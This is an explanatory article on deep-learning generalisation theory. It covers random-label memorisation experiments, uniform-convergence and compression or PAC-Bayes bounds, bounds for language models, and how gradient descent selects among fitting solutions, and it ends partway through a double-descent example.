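# Why neural networks generalise, how much data they need, and what this means for interpreting what they learn

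## What generalisation means and why surplus parameters make it puzzling

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Training sets these values using examples, each an input paired with the correct output. The training algorithm runs the inputs through the network, measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. The usual algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, repeats this on small random batches of examples until the error stops falling.

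Generalisation is success on inputs that were not among the training examples. A network trained on photographs of cats and dogs generalises if it also classifies new photographs correctly. Networks often generalise well even when they have many more parameters than training examples, and the reasons are still in dispute. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) expect a theory to emerge but grant that no unified framework yet explains why or how trained networks perform as they do.

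### The basic quantities

A trained network computes a function from inputs to outputs, called its learned mapping, *f*. Each layer takes the values of the layer before it, so one can split the network at any layer and write *f*(*x*) = *c*(*h*(*x*)), the notation used in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026). The first part, *h*, turns the input into a list of internal values, called the representation. The second part, *c*, called the head, turns the representation into an output. In an image classifier, *h* might turn the pixels into several hundred numbers, and *c* might be a single layer that scores each possible class. A feature is a property of the input, such as the presence of fur, that the network encodes internally and can use for its output.

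Now suppose that the training examples come independently from one source, a fixed but unknown probability distribution. For a classifier, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, give the standard definitions. The training error is the share of training examples that *f* gets wrong. The expected error is P[*f*(*X*) ≠ *Y*], the probability that *f* gets a fresh example (*X*, *Y*) from the same source wrong. The generalisation gap is the difference:

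gap = expected error on new data − error on the training data

Training usually minimises the loss, a smoother penalty than a count of mistakes, and the same definitions apply to average loss. Researchers can't compute the expected error exactly because they don't know the data distribution, so they estimate it from the error on a test set of examples held back from training. A small gap between training error and expected error does not guarantee a good network. A network that guesses at random among ten classes has a gap close to zero, but it is wrong about 90% of the time on both old and new data.

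### Many functions fit the same data

Curves through ten points show why fitting the data does not determine the function. Put the points at *x* = 1, 2, …, 10 with *y* = *x*, so that they lie on a straight line. The line fits all ten, and so does

*x* + *k*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)···(*x* − 10)

for any number *k*, because the product is zero at each of the ten points. Take *k* = 1/10!, which is about one in 3.6 million. The resulting curve stays within 0.02 of the line everywhere between 1 and 10. At *x* = 11 it gives 12 instead of 11, and at *x* = 20 it gives about 92,400 instead of 20. With a larger *k* the curve swings away between the points as well.

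The ten points do not favour one value of *k* over another. A learning method's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer some of the fitting functions over others. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) gives the simple example of a polynomial with very many terms and a penalty that grows with the power of *x*. If the data lie on a line, the method returns that line, and it uses higher powers only when they are needed to fit the data.

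A model is overparameterised if it can fit its training data in many different ways, as a polynomial with eleven coefficients can fit ten points. It interpolates if it fits every training example exactly or almost exactly, including the noise. Statistics textbooks have long warned that a curve through every noisy point follows the noise and so predicts badly. Yet overparameterised networks routinely interpolate and still predict well. Wilson points out that many large language models are not overparameterised, however, so surplus parameters cannot be a general requirement for good prediction.

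### The random-label experiments

*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) traces the puzzle to work by Bartlett in 1996 and by Neyshabur and colleagues in 2014. Its most famous demonstration, which changed the debate, is an experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one, so that a picture of a dog might be labelled "airplane". They then trained ordinary networks on the scrambled set without changing the settings. Since no rule connects these labels to the images, a network can reach low training error only by memorising them.

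Two of the designs, reduced versions of Inception and AlexNet, were convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. The others were multilayer perceptrons, simpler networks in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. All had between 1.2 and 1.7 million parameters, or roughly 24 to 35 for each training image. The table gives the accuracies that Zhang and colleagues measured without regularisation (techniques that discourage complicated solutions, such as a penalty on large weights); guessing would score 10%.

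| Network | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |
| Perceptron, one hidden layer | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

They repeated the test on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. A full-sized Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels without any tuning for the new task.

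Zhang and colleagues also damaged the images instead of the labels, and the networks still fitted the training set. They applied one fixed shuffle of the pixels to every image, then a different shuffle to each image, and finally replaced the images with Gaussian noise. In another experiment, they randomised each label with probability *p* and varied *p*. The networks reached zero training error at every *p*, while test error climbed steadily towards 90% as *p* increased. At intermediate values, the networks fitted all the wrong labels and still picked up the signal in the correct ones.

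Memorising random labels took longer, but Zhang and colleagues describe the slowdown as only a small constant factor, which the 2026 essay *The paper that killed deep learning theory* gives as 1.5 to 3.5. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) repeated the experiment with a different convolutional network and found a slowdown in the same range. They counted how many times each example had to pass through the network before training accuracy reached 95%. As the data set grew, the count fell towards about 10 for true labels and about 35 for random ones. These limits come from a curve fitted to single runs, which they offer only as a summary of their measurements. The fall is odd for random labels, because one label carries no information about another. It suggests that the networks do not store each example separately, as a lookup table would.

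A theorem in the 2016 paper shows that a network with one hidden layer and 2*n* + *d* weights can memorise any *n* numbers attached to *n* distinct inputs of dimension *d*. The proof projects the inputs onto a line, so that each becomes a single number, and sorts them. It then places a hinge just before each one. A hinge is a function that is zero up to a threshold and rises in a straight line after it. Only the first hinge affects the first point, only the first two affect the second, and so on, so one can choose the slopes one after another to match every target number. For the CIFAR-10 images, which Zhang and colleagues cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, 2*n* + *d* is about 102,000, and their smallest network had more than ten times that many weights.

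### What the experiments ruled out, and what they did not

The Inception run with true labels had zero training error and about 14% test error, a gap of 14 percentage points. The run with random labels had a gap of 90 points. Both runs used the same architecture, number of parameters, algorithm and settings, so these alone cannot explain why the gap was small in one of them. This rules out accounts based purely on what the network could fit, including the standard capacity measures of learning theory. In a 2021 republication, *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, Zhang and colleagues proposed a general test, under which a quantity that is the same for true and random labels cannot be a good measure of generalisation.

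As Sterkenburg and colleagues explain, gradient descent can reach more than a small set of simple functions, since training succeeded on the random labels. The puzzle therefore remains even if we consider only the functions that training can reach, rather than all those the architecture can express.

Zhang and colleagues similarly concluded that regularisation can help but is neither necessary nor sufficient for a small generalisation gap. Their CIFAR-10 results clearly support this, since Inception's test accuracy fell only from 89.05% to 85.75% without image cropping and weight penalties. On ImageNet, removing all the regularisers lowered accuracy by 18 points, from 77.84% to 59.80%. That is still far above chance (0.1%), but the drop is large enough to show that regularisation contributes to generalisation there.

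The experiment does not rule out explanations that take account of the data or of the particular function that training found. Wilson points out that a Gaussian process, a much older statistical method, reproduces the noisy-label results: it fits the altered labels with no training error, and its test accuracy falls steadily as more labels are altered. Guarantees based on how far the trained network can be compressed also pass the 2021 test, because a network that has fitted noise compresses badly. Wilson concludes that generalisation never needed rethinking. Sterkenburg and colleagues, however, argue that calling the chosen function simple explains little without a theorem linking a single function's simplicity to low error on new data.

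The experiments also do not show that networks memorise real data by brute force. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) trained a network 100 times, each time from a different random start and for one pass over the data. With real data, some examples were reliably easier than others, as one would expect if the network were picking up patterns that some examples fit better. With random data, the differences were much smaller. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (Maennel and colleagues, 2020) found that training networks on random labels first sometimes helped them learn fresh images with real labels, though under other conditions it hurt.

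In an experiment related to the example of the ten points, Attri and Guth trained sets of 20 networks that differed only in their starting parameters. With true labels, the networks in a set made similar predictions on new photographs. With random labels, they agreed almost perfectly on the training set but disagreed on new photographs, each with growing confidence. The starting parameters therefore decided which of the functions that fit the training data a network learned when the labels were random, but mattered much less when the labels were true.

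### Three questions that often run together

Writers on generalisation often fail to distinguish three questions, and answering one does not necessarily answer the others. The first is how large the generalisation gap will be, and how many examples would bring the error below a stated level with a stated probability (the sample complexity). The second is why training finds this function among all those that fit the training data. The third is what the network computes between input and output.

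A test set can estimate the gap for a particular network without any theory, but it doesn't explain why training chose that function. We can also know which function training chooses without being able to predict its error. For linear models, Zhang and colleagues show that gradient descent, started from zero, finds the solution with the smallest weights, as measured by the sum of their squares, among those that fit the training data. Yet the size of the weights does not predict the error. On a set of handwritten digits, preprocessing the images raised their size from about 220 to 390 while the test error halved.

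Knowing the function and its error does not tell us how the network computes the function either. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared training runs of one language model that differed only in the random seed. Two of the runs solved the same task with 99% and 97% accuracy. A single attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) was enough to carry the answer in one run, while it took five in the other.

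### New data from the same source, and data after a shift

The generalisation gap concerns new data from the same source as the training data. The wiggly curve with *k* = 1/10! would pass any test with points between 1 and 10, but it is useless at 20. Real applications often involve data from outside the training conditions, like the point at 20. *SULAND v2* (2026) is a benchmark for detecting surface landmines in camera images from drones and ground vehicles. Detectors ranked differently on test images from the training conditions than on images from shifted conditions, where terrain, lighting or viewpoint may differ. Larger detectors did not consistently hold up better than smaller ones of the same family.

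Quantities that predict the ordinary gap can fail in the same way. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) studied networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found that several measures that were weak predictors of the gap on same-source images tracked it better on corrupted images. A good test score is therefore evidence about one source of data, and applying it to another source requires further argument.

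### What it can mean to trust a representation as a map

Researchers who look inside a network often treat its representation as a map, either of how the network reaches its answers or of what the data describe. Trusting such a map can mean three different things.

It can mean that a description of the representation is faithful, i.e. true of the computation the network performs. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, distinguish an explanation that only gives the same outputs as the network from one whose intermediate steps match the network's. They also define faithfulness relative to a distribution of inputs, so a description may be faithful for ordinary photographs but not for unusual ones.

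Generalisation can mean that a network learns the same representation when it is retrained from a new random start. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, call this statistical identifiability. They require the representations to match only within a small tolerance, after a simple transformation such as a rotation of the internal values.

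It can also mean that the representation matches the hidden factors in the world that produced the data, such as the position of an object in a scene. Nelson and colleagues call this structural identifiability.

Evidence for one of these is not automatically evidence for another. If every training photograph of a landmine happened to show dry grass, a network might encode dry grass, and do so again each time someone retrained it. "This value tracks dry grass" would be a faithful description and a repeatable finding, but the value would still be a poor guide to where the mines are. He and colleagues' two runs show that a faithful description may not be repeatable, since a correct account of the run that needs one attention head is wrong about the run that needs five.

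## Guarantees on test error

A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how far a trained network's expected error can exceed its training error. Most bounds have the form

expected error ≤ training error + penalty

and hold with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number, such as 0.05, that one fixes in advance. The probability concerns the draw of the training examples. A sample can be unrepresentative by bad luck, and δ caps the chance of that. A bound is vacuous if it promises nothing better than random guessing, for instance an error of at most 130%.

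### From one function to all of them

Suppose first that someone fixes a function before collecting any data. Each example is then an independent trial, and the training error is an ordinary sample average. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the expected error exceeds the training error by more than *t* is at most exp(−2*nt*²), where *n* is the number of examples. Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for *t* gives a penalty of √(ln(1/δ)/(2*n*)). For *n* = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the penalty is about half a percentage point, which is why a held-out test set works so well.

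Training breaks the assumption because it picks the function after seeing the examples, based on its low error on them. With enough functions to choose from, some will fit by luck. The classical remedy is uniform convergence, which means proving that training error and expected error are close for every function in the class at once. The guarantee then holds whichever function training picks, but the bound on the gap between the two errors grows with the richness of the class.

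One measure of richness is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points to which the functions in the class can give every possible pattern of two labels. For example, rules on a line of the form "positive to the right of *t*, negative to the left" can give a single point either label, but they can never make the left of two points positive and the right one negative, so their VC dimension is 1. For a class of VC dimension *d*, the penalty is roughly √(*d*/*n*), which is small only if the number of examples *n* is much larger than *d*. Another measure, Rademacher complexity, is how well the best function in the class can match random ±1 labels on the inputs, averaged over random draws of the labels.

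For large networks, both measures are close to their worst values. The networks that memorised random labels can match noise almost perfectly, so their Rademacher penalty is about as large as the gap between training and test error can be. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) quotes a VC-dimension penalty that scales as depth times width divided by √*n*. For a network with five layers of 1,024 units trained on 50,000 examples, this penalty is about 23 before constants, and any value above 1 is useless.

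### Bounds that grow with more data

After the random-label experiments, theorists tried to replace the parameter count with something measured on the trained network. Bartlett and colleagues (2017) and Neyshabur and colleagues (2018) proved well-known bounds of this kind. Their penalties multiply the maximum stretch each layer can apply to its input by one another and by a measure of how far training moved the weights from their starting values. They then divide this product by √*n* and by the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the next highest score. Theorists hoped that networks trained on real data would have small weights and large margins.

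Nagarajan and Kolter tested whether these bounds fall as the training set grows, as test error does. They trained a network with five layers of 1,024 units on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, updating the weights after every example. They stopped when 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10, and repeated this for training sets of 128 to 32,768 images. Test error fell as *n*^−0.43. But the distance from the starting weights grew at least as fast as *n*^0.4, and the product of the stretching factors grew in proportion to *n*. This growth outweighed the √*n* in the denominator, so both bounds grew at about *n*^0.68. These powers mean that over a 256-fold increase in data, test error fell about elevenfold while the bounds rose more than fortyfold.

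The bounds do not grow in every setting, since they behaved better when the network trained on larger batches. But in an ordinary setting they rose while test error fell, so it is hard to see how the quantities in them could explain the fall.

### A classifier that uniform convergence cannot certify

Shrinking the class of functions does not always make the bound useful. Nagarajan and Kolter took the smallest class that could give any guarantee, which contains only the functions that the algorithm actually learns from typical training sets of the given source. They then constructed a case in which every function in this class has a tiny test error, but uniform convergence still gives a vacuous bound.

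The classifier in the example is linear. Each input has a few signal coordinates and *D* noise coordinates, where *D* is much larger than *n*, and its label *y* is +1 or −1. The signal part is 2*y***u**, where **u** is a fixed vector of squared length 1/*n*. The noise part is a Gaussian vector drawn separately for each input, with a squared length of about 32. The weights start at zero, and a single gradient step adds *y* times the input for every training example. The signal weights become 2*n***u**, and the noise weights become the sum of the training noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

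The classifier's score for an input is the sum of a signal contribution and a noise contribution, and the sign of the score is the predicted label. The signal always contributes 2*n***u** · 2*y***u** = 4*y*. The noise contribution depends on whether the weights already contain that input's noise vector:

| Input | From the signal | From the noise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New example | 4*y* | about 0 | about 4*y*, correct |
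| Training example | 4*y* | about 32*y* | about 36*y*, correct |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4*y* | about −32*y* | about −28*y*, wrong |

A new noise vector adds almost nothing to the classifier's output because, in so many dimensions, it is nearly at right angles to all the noise vectors in the training set. The classifier therefore generalises well. But if we reverse the noise in every training example and keep the signals and labels the same, the classifier gets every example wrong.

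A uniform bound may ignore a fraction δ of all possible training sets, but it cannot dismiss the reversed set as a rare case. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed set is exactly as probable as the original. The bound must also ignore the same training sets for every function, so it cannot leave out each function's own bad set. Whichever sets it ignores, some training sets remain along with their reversed versions. The function learned from such a set has an expected error near 0 but an error of 1 on the reversed set. A uniform bound must be at least as large as that difference, so it is close to 1.

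Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a trained neural network. They placed two classes of points on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions and trained a network with 100,000 hidden units on 4,096 to 65,536 of these points. Test error fell roughly as 1/√*n*. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and relabelled it to match. The network misclassified all the moved points because its decision boundary, which elsewhere ran between the spheres, bulged around each training point. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that large networks in general learn functions that are simple on a large scale but irregular close to the training data. These irregularities hardly affect test error, but they prevent uniform convergence.

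The proof covers bounds that limit the gap in both directions. In the example, the gap is in the harmless direction, because error on the reversed set is far above the expected error. A purely one-sided bound might avoid this result, though they knew of no easy way to make the existing tools one-sided. They also leave open whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with explicit regularisation. Deleting the noise weights from their linear classifier produces a classifier with very few parameters and a good bound. However, that bound applies only to the new classifier, and they prove that no argument based on uniform convergence can extend it to the original.

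### Giving each function its own penalty

The bounds so far apply the same penalty to every function in a class, while a countable-hypothesis bound gives each function its own. Before seeing the data, we assign each function *h* in a countable class a weight *P*(*h*), called a prior, with the weights summing to at most 1.

The derivation takes only a few lines. Let the error or loss on one example lie in a range of width Δ. Write R(*h*) for the test risk, which is the expected loss on new data, and R̂(*h*) for the training risk, which is the average loss on the training data. For a single fixed function, Hoeffding's inequality gives

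Pr[R(*h*) − R̂(*h*) > *t*] ≤ exp(−2*nt*²/Δ²).

Now divide the permitted failure probability δ among the functions in proportion to their weights, so that *h* receives δ*P*(*h*). Setting the right-hand side equal to δ*P*(*h*) and solving for *t* gives

R(*h*) ≤ R̂(*h*) + Δ√((log 1/*P*(*h*) + log 1/δ)/2*n*).

The probability that the inequality fails for at least one function is at most the sum of the shares, which is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, it holds for all the functions at once, including whichever one training selects. Wilson stresses that the prior need not be a true belief about the data, and that the training algorithm need not use it. A poorly chosen prior makes the bound loose but not invalid.

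A convenient prior is based on file size. It uses a code in which no function's bit string is the beginning of another's, and gives a function *h* that takes *C* bits the weight *P*(*h*) = 2^−*C*. Kraft's inequality ensures that these weights add up to at most 1. Then log 1/*P*(*h*) = *C* log 2, so the penalty depends on the compressed size of the trained network. The ideal code would use the shortest program that produces the function. The length of that program is the function's Kolmogorov complexity, which no algorithm can compute in general. However, the size of any file that reproduces the function gives an upper limit, apart from a small number of extra bits to mark where the file ends.

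Take *n* = 50,000 examples, errors between 0 and 1, and δ = 0.05. If the trained model fits into 8,000 bits, the penalty is

√((8,000 × 0.693 + 3.0)/100,000) ≈ 0.24.

A model with no training errors would then have an expected error of at most 24%. Storing ten million weights as ordinary 32-bit numbers instead would make the description 320 million bits long and the penalty about 47. In a task with ten classes, where guessing is wrong 90% of the time, the description must be smaller than about 117,000 bits, or 15 kilobytes, for the bound to guarantee a lower error than guessing.

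The same arithmetic shows how compression bounds pass the random-label test. A network that reproduces 50,000 random labels in ten classes stores about 166,000 bits of information about them, so for almost every such set of labels, its file must be at least about that long. The penalty then exceeds 1, and the bound guarantees nothing. True labels may allow a much shorter file. Wilson reports that Lotfi and colleagues (2022) compressed an image classifier with millions of parameters enough to bound its error on CIFAR-10 at 16.6%, with at least 95% probability.

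This is consistent with Nagarajan and Kolter's result, which extends to bounds with a separate value for each function, so the penalty must be large for their linear classifier too. The classifier's noise weights are a sum of random vectors, which no short file can reproduce. Compression bounds work for networks that someone has managed to compress, but a network can predict well even if no one has compressed it.

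The file size also depends on the code, and every function has a short description in some code. The guarantee still holds because we must choose the code before seeing the data. A small penalty is therefore evidence that the code, the network and the data suit one another, which is a narrower claim than saying the network is simple in an absolute sense.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

A PAC-Bayes bound ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") replaces the single trained function with a probability distribution *Q* over functions, such as the one produced by adding random noise to the trained weights. The bound gives an upper limit on the average test error of functions drawn from *Q*. Its penalty contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(*Q* ‖ *P*), which measures how much *Q* differs from the prior *P*, instead of log 1/*P*(*h*).

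The gain comes from not having to specify details that make no difference. Suppose the prior spreads one weight evenly over an interval, and specifying its trained value precisely would take ten bits. If any value in a certain eighth of the interval works equally well, *Q* can spread evenly over that eighth, and the divergence is log 8, or three bits rather than ten. Networks that still work well after large changes to their weights therefore get smaller penalties, which is one reason many researchers associate such "flat" solutions with good generalisation.

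Dziugaite and Roy (2017) used this approach on MNIST. Wilson reports that their bound was non-vacuous for networks trained on the real digits but vacuous when the data were noisy. The bound applies to networks with random noise added to their weights. Nagarajan and Kolter suspect that adding noise, like compressing a network, helps because it suppresses the fine irregularities that make uniform convergence fail for the original network.

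### Bounds for language models

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, had to solve three problems to get a bound for such models. Tokens in a text depend on one another, so the researchers treated whole documents as the independent examples. The usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, has no upper limit, so they capped it by mixing the model's predictions with a small share of uniform guessing. The models were also far too large to describe in a short file, so the researchers trained them from the start in a form that compresses well.

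Lotfi and colleagues obtained one bound on the share of wrong next-token predictions and one on the loss, and both were better than random guessing. This is a weak guarantee, but it rules out a model that only recites its training documents. They computed bounds for models with more than 800 million parameters and found that larger models had better bounds.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, point out that the document-level bounds require compressing a model more than a hundredfold, which severely harms its performance. They follow later work by Lotfi and colleagues in counting tokens instead of documents as examples, which gives far more of them. They also tighten the inequality so that, if the loss varies little from token to token, the penalty is nearly proportional to the description length per token rather than to its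 square root. This makes the penalty smaller when that length is small.

Their description length per token is roughly (*N*/*D*) × *b* × log 2, where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of training tokens and *b* the number of bits kept for each parameter after rounding. For a fixed amount of computation, the best results come from about 20 tokens per parameter, so *N*/*D* is about 1/20. With three bits per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, Finzi and colleagues estimate the parts of the penalty as follows, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits):

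| Part of the penalty | Nats per token |
|---|---|
| Description length times the loss of random guessing | 1.22 |
| Variation of the loss between tokens | 0.03 |
| Mixing in uniform guesses | 0.47 |
| Rounding the parameters | 0.10 |
| Total | about 1.8 |

The training loss of such a model is around 2 nats, so the bound guarantees a test loss of at most about 3.8 nats, while random guessing gives a loss of nearly 11. A loss of 2 nats means that the model gives the correct token a probability of about 13% (as a geometric mean), and the bound guarantees at least about 2%.

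Finzi and colleagues argue that the bound tightens as models grow. In Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, they found that the loss varied less in larger models and that rounding increased it less. But these two parts make up only 0.13 of the 1.8 nats in the estimate above, so a large improvement has to come from describing each parameter in fewer bits. Finzi and colleagues argue that this is possible because the information a model takes in from its data grows more slowly than its number of parameters.

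Counting tokens also narrows what the bound covers. The token-level bound compares the loss on the actual next tokens with the average loss over other tokens that might have followed the same training text, so it doesn't cover the new contexts that users supply. The document-level bound covers new documents from the same source, which makes it more relevant even though it requires such severe compression.

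### When no tight bound can exist

A bound can be correct and still be far above the true error. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) calls a bound uniformly tight if it stays close to the true error for every algorithm and every source of data. The paper proves that no bound can be uniformly tight in the overparameterised setting if it uses only the training set, the learned function and the function class.

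To see why, suppose the class can give every pattern of labels to *d* inputs, the training set covers half of them, and the learned function fits it perfectly. The error over all *d* inputs is zero if the algorithm happened to favour the true function. It is about a quarter if the algorithm picked at random among the functions that fit, because the learned function is then wrong on about half of the unseen inputs. The training set and the learned function can be identical in the two cases, so any formula based only on them gives the same estimate for both and must be off by at least 1/8 in one. Gastpar and colleagues show that such failures affect about half of the combinations of algorithm and data source in this setting.

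Letting the formula depend on the algorithm as well helps less than one might expect. In one task, the inputs and labels consist of whole numbers modulo 11, and the true rule is a weighted sum of the input coordinates. Any two different rules agree on exactly one input in eleven, so the learned rule is either perfect or wrong on about 91% of inputs. With fewer examples than coordinates, several rules fit the training set. An algorithm biased towards some of them succeeds if the true rule is among those, but the training set is not enough to determine whether it is. For a natural family of such algorithms, every estimate of the error is off by at least 0.45 with a probability of more than 0.4, while a coin toss between "perfect" and "91% wrong" would be off half the time.

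These theorems do not apply to estimates from a held-out set, because the algorithm did not use those examples. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that others may see uniform tightness as too strict a requirement, since in practice it is easy to check whether a bound is tight for a particular network. They advise anyone who proposes a bound to state which data sources or algorithms it is meant to be tight for.

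In a sequel, *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2025) study what separates algorithms that have tight bounds from those that don't. An algorithm has a tight bound if removing several training examples hardly changes its loss. Some inductive biases make an algorithm too unstable to have a tight bound. To show this, the researchers construct families of functions for a class of VC dimension *d* and at most √*d*/10 training examples. If an algorithm always picks from such a family when some member fits the data, every estimate of its error is off by at least 1/4 with probability at least 1/6. They leave open what happens when the number of examples lies between √*d* and *d*.

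According to *Generalization Bounds via Vector-Valued Lp Correlation Vα* (2026), the sequel's general criterion is that tight bounds exist exactly when the expected loss has a small variance given the training sample, meaning that the sample leaves little doubt about the error. This nearly restates what a tight bound is, but it implies that when the sample does leave doubt, only an assumption about the data or the algorithm can remove it. Compression bounds make no such assumption, so they must be loose in some cases, and failing to compress a network into a short file is no sign that it generalises badly.

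### Whether generalisation is already explained

Wilson's view that generalisation never needed rethinking rests largely on PAC-Bayes and countable-hypothesis bounds, which are decades old. They do not penalise a network for being able to fit noise, and they give meaningful numbers for networks with millions of parameters. Wilson also cites evidence that larger networks can take less memory to store after training than smaller ones, which would explain why extra parameters help. He does not claim that deep learning is fully understood, and he considers it an open question why larger models are more strongly biased towards compressible functions.

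Simon and colleagues think it likely that training favours simple functions and that learning is a form of compression, but they think there is still no account of how the architecture, the training process and the data combine to bring this about. They expect that account to come from a theory modelled on physics, which they call learning mechanics. It would start from the equations of training and predict average quantities, such as the test loss, instead of proving worst-case guarantees. As one success, they cite a rule for adjusting the learning rate (the size of the training steps) to a network's width, which lets engineers tune a small network and reuse the setting for a large one.

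LawrenceC, who writes on the forum LessWrong, reviewed this programme in April 2026 and thought it too modest, because a theory of coarse averages would not explain which algorithm a particular network has learned. LawrenceC partly retracted the criticism in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. LawrenceC had associated the theory of infinitely wide networks with a limit in which internal features stay fixed during training, unlike in real networks. LawrenceC then read about a second limit, in which features do change, and about a line of work that led from it and from studies of untrained networks to the learning-rate rule. LawrenceC considered this cumulative progress with a practical result, but still considers a theory of why overparameterised networks generalise far from established, and calls the results of Zhang and colleagues and of Nagarajan and Kolter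 damning for the older PAC-Bayes and uniform-convergence approaches.

That verdict seems right for uniform convergence over a whole class of networks, but it is too broad for PAC-Bayes and compression bounds. The fact that networks can fit random labels does not refute a bound whose penalty rises when a network memorises them. Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem rules out good bounds only for the unmodified classifiers in their examples.

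The bounds do not fully support Wilson's conclusion, however. They show that if a network fits the data and has a short description, its test error is probably low, but not that ordinary training produces such networks. The 2023 language-model bounds are weak evidence that it does, because Lotfi and colleagues restricted training so that the result would compress. They showed that a compressible model with some predictive ability exists, but a normally trained model may reach its much better predictions in another way. Simon and colleagues are therefore right that the main question remains open, although their own programme has not yet produced an answer.

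### Why a short description need not be readable

It is tempting to think that if a network has a short description, someone could read it and learn how the network works. But the penalty depends only on the number of bits, and the method Lotfi and colleagues used shows how little the bits can mean to a reader. They start from random weights **θ**₀, which a computer can regenerate from a short seed. Training may adjust only a short list of numbers **w**, and a fixed random matrix *P* spreads these over a much larger set of parameters:

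**θ** = **θ**₀ + *P***w**.

In the language models, these parameters are the entries of thin matrices whose products give the changes to the full weights. Finally, the numbers in **w** are rounded to a few levels, and the common levels are encoded in fewer bits than the rare ones.

The resulting file is small because it leaves out everything that the seed can regenerate. Each number in **w** shifts many weights at once in a random direction, so there is no reason for it to correspond to a feature such as fur or a grammatical subject. A different seed would give different numbers, even if the network predicted equally well. Understanding how the network reaches its answers would require expanding the file into the full set of weights and studying those.

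The 8,000-bit model in the earlier example would take up as much space as 1,000 characters of English, or one long paragraph. A paragraph that explained how to tell ten kinds of object apart would be an interpretation of the network, but its penalty would be 0.24, the same as for 1,000 coded bytes that explain nothing to a reader.

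## How gradient descent selects among solutions that fit

Unlike compression bounds, the training algorithm helps explain why training finds functions that generalise. Gradient descent can reach different functions that fit the training data, depending on its starting point, step size and loss function.

A preference among those functions helps only if it suits the source of the data, and no preference suits every source. Gerbelot, Karagulyan and colleagues (2023), in *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning*, quote the "no free lunch" theorem for two-class tasks. For any learning method, there is a source of data on which some rule makes no errors, yet the method's expected error after *m* examples is at least 1/2 − *m*/(2*N*), where *N* is the number of possible inputs. With 1,000 examples and a million possible inputs, this lower bound is 49.95%.

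### The smallest fit in linear regression

Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of the inputs. If there are two weights and a single training example with input (1, 2) and target 5, every pair of weights with *w*₁ + 2*w*₂ = 5 fits the example exactly, including (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2).

For the loss ½(*w*₁ + 2*w*₂ − 5)², the gradient is the prediction error times the input (1, 2). Every step therefore moves the weights along the direction (1, 2), and from zero they can reach only multiples of it. With a step size of 0.1, the error halves at each step:

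| Step | Weights | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.5, 1) | 2.5 |
| 2 | (0.75, 1.5) | 3.75 |
| 3 | (0.875, 1.75) | 4.375 |
| Limit | (1, 2) | 5 |

Every fit has the form (1, 2) + *t*(2, −1). The two vectors are at right angles, so the squared length of a fit is 5 + 5*t*², which is smallest at *t* = 0. Gradient descent has found the minimum-norm solution, although the loss has no penalty on large weights.

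The solution that gradient descent reaches depends on where it starts. From (2, −1), which also predicts 0, the same steps lead to (3, 1), because gradient descent never changes the part of the weights at right angles to the data. Lafon and Thomas (2021), in *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning*, prove the general result, which requires fewer examples than weights, linearly independent inputs, a small enough step size, and a start at zero or at some combination of the training inputs.

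Which fit is smallest also depends on how we encode the data, including the units we use. If someone records the second input in units half as large, the example becomes (1, 4). The smallest fit then corresponds to weights of about 0.29 and 2.35 in the original units instead of 1 and 2, so it makes different predictions on new inputs.

### Why the error peaks and then falls again

Lafon and Thomas use minimum-norm regression to explain double descent, in which test error rises as a model grows, peaks when the model can only just fit the training data, and then falls again. In their example, the target depends on 100 independent Gaussian inputs of variance 1. The squares of the true weights sum to 1, and the noise has variance 0.04. The model sees 40 examples and uses only *p* of the inputs, chosen at random. Their formula gives these expected squared errors on new data:

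| Inputs used (*p*) | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 |
| 20 | 1.72 |
| 38 | 25.7 |
| 39 to 41 | infinite |
| 42 | 25.4 |
| 50 | 3.04 |
| 70 | 1.11 |
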